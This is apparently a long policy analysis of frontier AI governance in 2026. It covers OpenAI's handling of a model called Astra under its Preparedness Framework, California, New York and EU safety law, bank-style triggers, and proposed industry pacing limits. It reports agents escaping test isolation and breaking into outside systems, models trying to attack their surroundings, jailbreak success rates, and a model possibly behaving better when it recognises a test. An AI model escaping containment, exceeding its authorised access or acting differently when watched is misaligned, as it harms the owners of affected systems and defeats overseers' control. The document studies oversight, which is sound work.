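OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) includes an example close to the Astra case. In the example, staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards are in place, and outside auditors, if the company can find qualified ones, confirm that the safeguards work. The framework also calls pausing a "last resort" and allows work that makes a model safer. Under either version, OpenAI could have argued for continuing some of its work on Astra, but the 2023 text made it harder to continue before the safeguards existed.

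The 2025 revision was stricter in one respect. Under the 2023 version, a model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", which would be almost impossible to demonstrate. OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra might not have met the original wording.

### Safeguards written under pressure

OpenAI had also planned to settle more of the details in advance. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so when Astra's results came in, so it had to work out what a Critical standard required while a valuable product was waiting for release. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient 25 days after its first announcement about Astra.

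The September post names two dangers that the safeguards must control: people using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and Astra taking unauthorised harmful actions. OpenAI published several measurements of its safeguards but not the pass marks its framework calls for. It may have set them internally, but without seeing them, readers can't tell whether Astra passed comfortably or barely.

In one set of tests, people or software tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also uses classifiers and investigates suspicious accounts. The post doesn't include the most important figure,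 which is how often an attacker could beat all of these safeguards together.

Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The result is relevant because the test measured the behaviour that had just caused an accident. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, and a model that recognised the test might have behaved better than usual.

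OpenAI made the final judgment itself. On 7 August it promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, and it used outside testers to look for weaknesses in the safeguards. But under the framework, outsiders can only advise. The framework also sets no standard for how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, an omission that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises. OpenAI therefore had almost complete discretion over the decision on Astra.

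There was also some doubt about who inside the company was doing the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### How much credit OpenAI deserves

OpenAI could have avoided the Critical rating by arguing that the detailed evidence it published, which concerned a well-protected browser and an operating system, didn't cover "many" systems. Instead, it announced its suspicion the day after reaching it and restricted work on Astra before it was certain. It later justified the release on the basis of its safeguards rather than its waiver clause.

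Honouring the trigger also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Forlini reports that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She thinks it matters that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not that they wait for a fixed period.

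Still, the summer of 2026 was an unusually easy time for OpenAI to keep this promise. The breach had embarrassed the company, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. The framework also let OpenAI end a halt by specifying its own safeguards, so declaring Astra Critical didn't mean stopping for years. This fits Karnofsky's argument that companies are more willing to admit that a model has crossed a threshold when the consequences are bearable. The episode doesn't show what OpenAI would do if adequate safeguards took a year to build and a rival was about to release a similar model.

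The critics' best point is that OpenAI itself wrote the rule, decided when Astra had met it, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Two weeks before it finished applying the rule, OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite it. It said it wanted to extend the framework, and rules written in 2023 and 2025 probably did need updating. But revising a rule during its first serious test makes it hard for outsiders to know which version to hold the company to.

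### A second pause in September

On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two barriers.

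That was far quicker than in May and June, when staff saw models reach the internet and let the testing continue. But staff still took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If this was a highest-priority alert, that was about five times the 30 minutes the August rules allowed.

OpenAI has since made the response less dependent on staff. It now stops research work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It has also built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

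### The missing revision

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised Preparedness Framework by early December. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November include updated rules for how its models should behave, but no new framework. OpenAI has published parts of its new approach separately.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company said it was working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

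OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the document divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, it may have access to the internet, the company's source code and internal messages, so its own behaviour matters more.

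These documents address the problem the breach exposed, since they cover models that may never be released to the public. They are less informative about what OpenAI must do when a model becomes Critical and who checks that it has done so, which is the problem Astra exposed. Until OpenAI replaces the 2025 framework, the framework's instruction to halt still applies to models that reach Critical in biology or automated AI research, and it doesn't specify the safeguards that would let work resume.

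## What the law requires of each

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began as a voluntary policy, as did its main rivals' frameworks. A developer that ignored its own policy risked embarrassment, but usually not a penalty. California's S.B. 53 changed this for the largest developers on 1 January 2026 by requiring them to publish a framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do much the same from January 2027. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers directly, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

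| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Promised in advance | A published framework that the company must follow, and a report with each new model | The same framework and model report | Act: assess and reduce severe risks. Code: a framework with risk tiers and safeguards, and a model report |
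| Watched and reported afterwards | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk from internal use | Critical safety incidents, and risk from internal use | Serious incidents, and updated model reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
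| Enforcer | Attorney General | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |

### Who has to comply

S.B. 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would come under the law once its developer added 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

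Every developer above California's compute threshold must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue need a framework. A developer that had raised billions from investors but had no revenue would not need one. The law's penalties also apply only to the larger developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

### What counts as an incident

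A developer in California must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

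The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control, but California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions explain why. Nobody was hurt, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. Only the deception clause might have applied, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is designed to elicit an escape.

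S.B. 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly in its whistleblower protections than in its reporting duty. The whistleblower definition includes theft of a model's weights that only damages property, but the reporting duty covers property damage only if it reaches the catastrophic level.

The EU's code gives a signatory two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. OpenAI never meant to sell the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so the five-day deadline may not have applied to it. California's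 law covers internal use, but its definition of an incident is too narrow to include this breach.

Even a broader definition would have solved only part of the problem in the Medicare case. OpenAI had recorded that breach by 12 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If the breach had been reportable, New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the code's on 17 August and California's on 27 August. But these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. They would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and a company that searches its logs less thoroughly will face fewer deadlines. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for serious incidents. In California, a large developer must describe how it identifies them, but can choose the method.

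S.B. 53 reports also go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unless someone is in imminent danger, a developer whose model entered another party's system can comply without telling that system's owner.

### Can a developer weaken its framework?

A large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how well the safeguards must work, so a company may promise to halt development at a certain level of danger, or merely to review its options.

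The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the statute doesn't prohibit weakening a commitment. A weaker framework therefore appears lawful, as long as it still covers the ten subjects and the company explains the change honestly.

The statute also doesn't settle which version of a framework applies during the 30 days a developer has to publish a change. Suppose that on 1 March a developer deletes a promise to delay risky releases. It releases a model on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. A court might decide that the old version still applied on 2 March because it was the only one the public had seen. The developer must also publish a report with the model summarising the steps it took under its framework, which might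 reveal the change sooner. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

Less than eight weeks after S.B. 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the law's amendment rule seems to allow this. A company can also keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put more modest ones in the document the state enforces. This was part of Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's separate compliance framework.

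The law penalises developers for breaking promises but not for making weak ones, so they have a reason to promise less or to be vague. A dispute in February 2026 showed how vagueness can help. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking S.B. 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model rated High for cybersecurity, without safeguards against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. A court would have had to interpret the wording before deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

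California's fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation, in about 26 minutes, and would lose far more by delaying a major release by a day. Under the EU Act, the same company could be fined up to $600 million. A California prosecutor might be able to count several violations, and a company that openly broke its framework would suffer in other ways, but the fine alone is unlikely to make a developer keep an expensive commitment.

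S.B. 53 has one rule that a company can't amend. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule limits what a company can claim about its safeguards but not how far it can weaken them.

New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency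 reports as identical, so a weaker framework is probably lawful in New York too.

The main difference is that New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules. The office could use this power to limit what developers leave out, although it is unclear how far the statute would let it go. In September, Governor Hochul raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The same announcement introduced the office's first full-time employee, so it may be some time before the office can challenge a large developer's technical judgment.

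A signatory to the EU code of practice that changes its framework must record how and why, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days. The code also requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but under the code it must still assess harmful manipulation.

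The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of what they committed to in their frameworks. A developer can therefore follow its framework and still break the law. The Commission can order the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But signatories decide, within broad criteria, how much risk is acceptable. To challenge a weakened framework, the Commission would usually have to show that a company's judgment about risk was wrong, which is much harder than showing that it missed a deadline.

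### What the first year has produced

California has not yet published figures on how many incidents developers have reported under S.B. 53. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first annual summary until 2027. That summary will combine and anonymize the reports, so it won't show which company had which incident. The Attorney General's annual summaries of whistleblower reports also start in 2027. No fine under S.B. 53 appears to be public. The Commission does not appear to have published a count of serious incidents involving general-purpose models, or to have fined anyone over such an incident.

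The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, led by Scott Singer and published in November 2026, is mainly a guide to carrying out S.B. 53 rather than a measurement of its results. It treats basic questions as still open, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. Their experience is useful, but it is also a reason to want other assessments.

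Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) identified a related weakness before the law took effect. S.B. 53 holds companies to their commitments but provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first major case fits that prediction fairly well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the breach became public, and Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September.

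Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not S.B. 53. This may be because those laws are broader. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the state doesn't have to show that anyone died or that the damage reached $1 billion. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how carefully it supervised its tests. Lecher (2026) reported in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that the state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how the company operates.

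No court has ruled on these allegations, but the complaint includes a figure that no reporting system had made public. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had published 19 cases by mid-October, though the two figures may use different definitions and many of the 80 may have been trivial. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set of incidents and answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. If an investigator with subpoena powers had this much trouble getting details, a reporting duty that covers only the worst incidents was unlikely to reveal much.

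In August, OpenAI called for S.B. 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The past year partly supports this argument, since a legislature that had written detailed rules in 2025 might well have concentrated on released products and missed agents in testing. But transparency helps later lawmakers only if the important facts reach the government, and S.B. 53 did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face breach to the government.

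### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most of these laws determine whom they cover by the computation used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for focusing on the company instead. A law might cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, and regulate how it manages risk across all its work, including security, testing, internal use and the reporting of problems.

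A spending threshold is harder to avoid than a training-computation threshold, because it is hard to stay at the frontier without spending heavily. Company-wide duties also cover the period before release. The events of 2026 considerably strengthen the argument for covering that period, because the worst known accidents involved internal agents and models in testing. A regulator that looked only at finished products would have missed them, while one that inspected OpenAI's processes could have asked why staff let the tests continue after an alert.

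S.B. 53 already moves partly in this direction. Its framework duty depends partly on a company's revenue, and developers must send the state a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the law still depends on a computing threshold, which the state's Department of Technology must review every year from 2027.

Company-based regulation has two weaknesses. It would miss a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by modifying one whose weights a larger developer had published. The legislature acknowledged in S.B. 53 that smaller developers might eventually need their own rules. Inspecting a company's processes can also turn into checking its paperwork. An auditor can confirm that a committee met and signed a form without knowing whether its decision was sensible. Anthropic's limited outside review has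 much the same problem.

These weaknesses are reasons to keep some rules for models, especially those with published weights. But regulating the company seems the better starting point for the few companies that do most frontier development.

### Requiring approval before release

None of the three laws requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a frontier model. Moses (November 2026) observed in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

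The case for requiring permission rests on irreversible harm and on Shavell's point about companies that could do more damage than they can pay for. Requiring permission would also shift the burden of uncertainty to the developer. At present, a developer with ambiguous test results can still release its model. If it had to convince a regulator that the model was safe, the same results would delay the release.

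But a regulator would have to judge models by the same unreliable tests, probably with less expertise than the developer. It might approve a dangerous model that had performed below its real ability in testing, or hold back a safe one for months while a less careful foreign rival went ahead. Developers also update models often. If each review took 60 days and a company released a significant update every 30, it would always have about two updates under review, unless the regulator had approved a plan for routine changes.

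Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent either the Hugging Face or the Medicare breach. To prevent accidents like those, a regulator would have to approve the conditions for training, testing and internal use, which would intrude much further into a company's work. The case for approval at release is strongest for published weights, since nobody can recall them.

California is considering rules that would fall between disclosure and approval. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations under which the state would write baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design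 its own successors. These rules would remove much of the freedom S.B. 53 gives developers over the content of their frameworks, because a company could no longer amend its framework to fall below the state's minimum.

These recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. Lawmakers could make a bill take effect sooner with a two-thirds vote.

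California has adopted S.B. 813, which creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. If someone later sues a developer, an audit is relevant to the company's liability but doesn't settle it. That is a sensible choice under Kolstad and colleagues' theory, because a company that passes an audit still has to worry about lawsuits.

### What Washington might change

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The proposal that comes closest to requiring approval is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their systems, with fines of at least $1 million for each day of violation. A daily fine would be a much stronger deterrent than California's single payment. The bill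 will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. In March 2026, it asked Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development and advised against creating a new federal regulator. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, companies were starting by October to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that the president had laid out. Duball also described reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Federal policy therefore combines voluntary promises, which companies can withdraw, with investigations after something has gone wrong.

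The federal government could also weaken the state laws. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and S.B. 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers would still have to meet the EU's requirements for models they sell in Europe, but no state could make them follow their published frameworks.

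## How to combine the two

US banking law has combined advance commitments with ongoing monitoring for more than 30 years. Supervisors monitor each bank through examinations and quarterly accounts, and if its capital falls below certain levels, the law specifies much of what they must do next. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or the government's deposit insurance fund do.

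Congress introduced this system, called prompt corrective action, in 1991 to limit regulators' freedom to delay. During the 1980s, regulators had let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the hope that they would recover. Some gambled on risky loans, and the clean-up cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. Each delay may have looked reasonable at the time, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

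### Prompt corrective action

The law sorts banks into five categories, partly by their leverage ratio, which is core capital as a share of assets. Banks must also meet ratios that give riskier assets more weight, and a bank that falls short on any one of these measures drops to the lower category. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs the insurance fund.

| Category | Leverage ratio | What follows |
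|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and acquisitions |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must also take at least one stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
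| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Regulators must generally take over the bank within 90 days |

The steps get harsher gradually, so regulators don't have to choose between doing nothing and closing the bank. To leave a critically undercapitalised bank open, they need the agreement of the FDIC, which will have to pay if the delay goes badly. That decision expires after 90 days unless they renew it. When a failure costs the deposit insurance fund a lot, an inspector general has to investigate how the supervisors handled the bank.

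The system did poorly in the crisis that began in 2008. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2011 that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process because it lacked capital and then failed had cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' size, those losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

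The GAO put much of the blame on the trigger. Reported capital falls only once a bank has recognised its losses, and trouble usually shows up earlier in its loans, earnings or management. Suppose a bank reports assets of 100 and capital of 6, but its loans are worth 5 less than its accounts show. Its true capital is 1, or about 1% of its assets. Supervisors going by the reported ratio would put it in the top category when they should be preparing to close it.

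Regulators still acted late under a rule meant to make them act promptly. The economists Rebel Cole and Lawrence White estimated in 2017 that delays in closing the banks that failed between 2007 and 2014 had cost the fund about $18.5 billion, more than a third of its losses on them.

Silicon Valley Bank was still well capitalised by these measures when it failed in March 2023. Rising interest rates had cut the market value of its bonds, but most of that loss didn't count against its capital. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had 31 open findings about weaknesses there and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Customers then withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, too fast for a quarterly ratio to give any warning. In 2024 the GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers that don't depend on capital.

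Most of the regulators the GAO interviewed still valued the system, because it pushed banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. Without it, regulators might have waited even longer to act. The fault was mainly in the trigger, and frontier AI governance could easily have the same problem. A count of confirmed incidents, for example, rises only after something has gone wrong. A developer would get earlier warning from agents probing the edges of a test environment, or from safety fixes that are months overdue. Earlier signals produce more false alarms, so they are better suited to mild responses, such as a closer look or a short pause.

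### Five designs for frontier AI

A developer can choose a response in advance and have its monitoring results trigger it. OpenAI did this by making a pause the default response to its most serious alerts. The main benefit is protection against dangers that pre-release tests miss. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) described clearer rules at OpenAI for escalating concerns and called for a legal duty to send prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into during development or testing. Such a duty could have shortened the Medicare delay by weeks.

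Warnings from staff can also serve as triggers, but they should require a response just as software alerts should. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy that gave its employees more ways to report possible breaches of its safety framework, or to ask about them informally. OpenAI's staff noticed models reaching the internet in May, but the testing continued.

Setting the trigger's sensitivity is a matter of trading false stops against missed dangers. Suppose false alerts that look serious arrive at random, on average once every two months, and the developer stops work if it gets two in one month. The chance of a needless stop in any month is

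1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) = 0.09

or 9%, which comes to about one a year. If a model were misbehaving and setting off three alerts a month, the rule would catch it in the first month about 80% of the time. These figures assume that the company keeps looking equally hard. A company that stops work whenever it finds two problems has a reason to find only one, so the trigger should also include failures of the monitoring itself, such as missing examples that testers have planted.

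A stop can also begin automatically and end on a fixed date unless someone renews it. This makes it easier to act on weak evidence. In the earlier example, a developer had to be 75% sure that its model had crossed a threshold before a pause was worthwhile. A two-week stop that cost 2 instead of 15 would be worthwhile at 10%. Anthropic's six-week delay has a similar form, though no rule required it. But a company can wait for the stop to end without learning anything. Where the evidence of danger is strong, it makes more sense to reverse the default, as banking law does, so that permission to continue expires unless someone renews it.

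Either default will do little if the developer controls the renewal, which is the argument for having an outside body decide whether a trigger has been met. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with the outside "embedded evaluators" promised in September. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with AI companies, advocates similar steps across the industry. Embedded evaluators can see what a published report leaves out, but they would also need authority to declare a trigger met when the chief executive disagrees.

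Executives may be too slow to stop work because their company bears the cost, but an outside panel that bears none of it may stop work too readily. Requiring the panel to meet deadlines and publish its reasons would help. Banking law has a neater solution, since the FDIC stands to lose money from a delay. AI has no equivalent, although an insurer that covered a developer's liability might come close, if any insurer would accept losses that large.

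None of this helps a company that stops while its rivals carry on. In the earlier example of five companies selling similar models, one company's withdrawal made almost no difference to the risk, but all five withdrawing together could have removed it. A company might therefore commit on condition that the others do the same. Anthropic already ties some of its duties to what competitors do. A clearer version would be an open offer with the same terms for everyone, which takes effect once enough companies have signed.

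It is hard to decide how many companies must sign before the offer takes effect. If each of the five has an independent 80% chance of signing, all five will sign only 33% of the time. An offer that needs four signatures will take effect 74% of the time, but may leave one company free to go ahead alone. The companies also need a way to check on each other, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree among themselves, so a government would probably have to be involved.

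Some dangers are too poorly understood for anyone to choose the response beforehand. A developer can still decide in advance who will examine the evidence, by what date, and what they must publish, while leaving the outcome open. According to Lehane, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider use inside the company. Procedures like this can deal with abilities nobody has thought of, and they don't go out of date as quickly as a test score. But a company can follow every step and still make a bad decision. It helps if the people deciding write down, before seeing the results, which findings would lead them to say no, because otherwise they can find a reason to accept almost anything.

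### Proposals to pace the whole industry

In 2026, the heads of two leading developers began to argue for limits on every developer. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In an essay that autumn, he proposed three steps: embedding evaluators at AI companies, having industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of development, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

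In his November essay, Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation. The first three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two would restrict development more directly. They are speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI without human direction, and a broader effort to pace the frontier. Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, and hopes to "formalize" them over time. Formalizing them could leave less to the company's discretion than the six-week delay did. But Anthropic has not yet written down what would trigger the next delay or who could end it, so the framework remains mostly an intention.

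Amodei also wants companies that comply with any new law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, in line with the theory of Kolstad and colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on liability but considers the standard Anthropic is setting for the industry "woefully inadequate". He objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. If careful work is enough, a slower pace gives developers time to do it, but if it isn't, they will need to stop at some point, and Amodei still opposes a pause.

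In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

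The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a more concrete condition on 22 November. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. Progress in monitoring would then help determine when an advance commitment ends. This makes sense because a developer that can't tell what its model is doing can't count on catching problems after release. It could also encourage companies to invest in monitoring, since better monitoring would allow them to go further.

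### Perplexity as a limit

A shared limit needs a measure that works for every company, as a capital ratio does for banks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the token that actually comes next had probability *pᵢ*, then over *N* tokens

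loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Developers usually measure loss after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be.

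This is attractive because nobody has to guess which ability will be dangerous. Loss has also kept falling steadily enough to be useful, while many benchmarks have become too easy. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

Comparing companies' losses is hard because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second company appears to be far past the limit. An auditor could fix this by giving every company the same text and measuring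 loss per character.

A more serious objection is that perplexity leaves out what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Don't Worry About the Vase* finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved up to late 2025. It would restrict more now, because the company's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

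Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and by Lorica's account Kaplan was concerned that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

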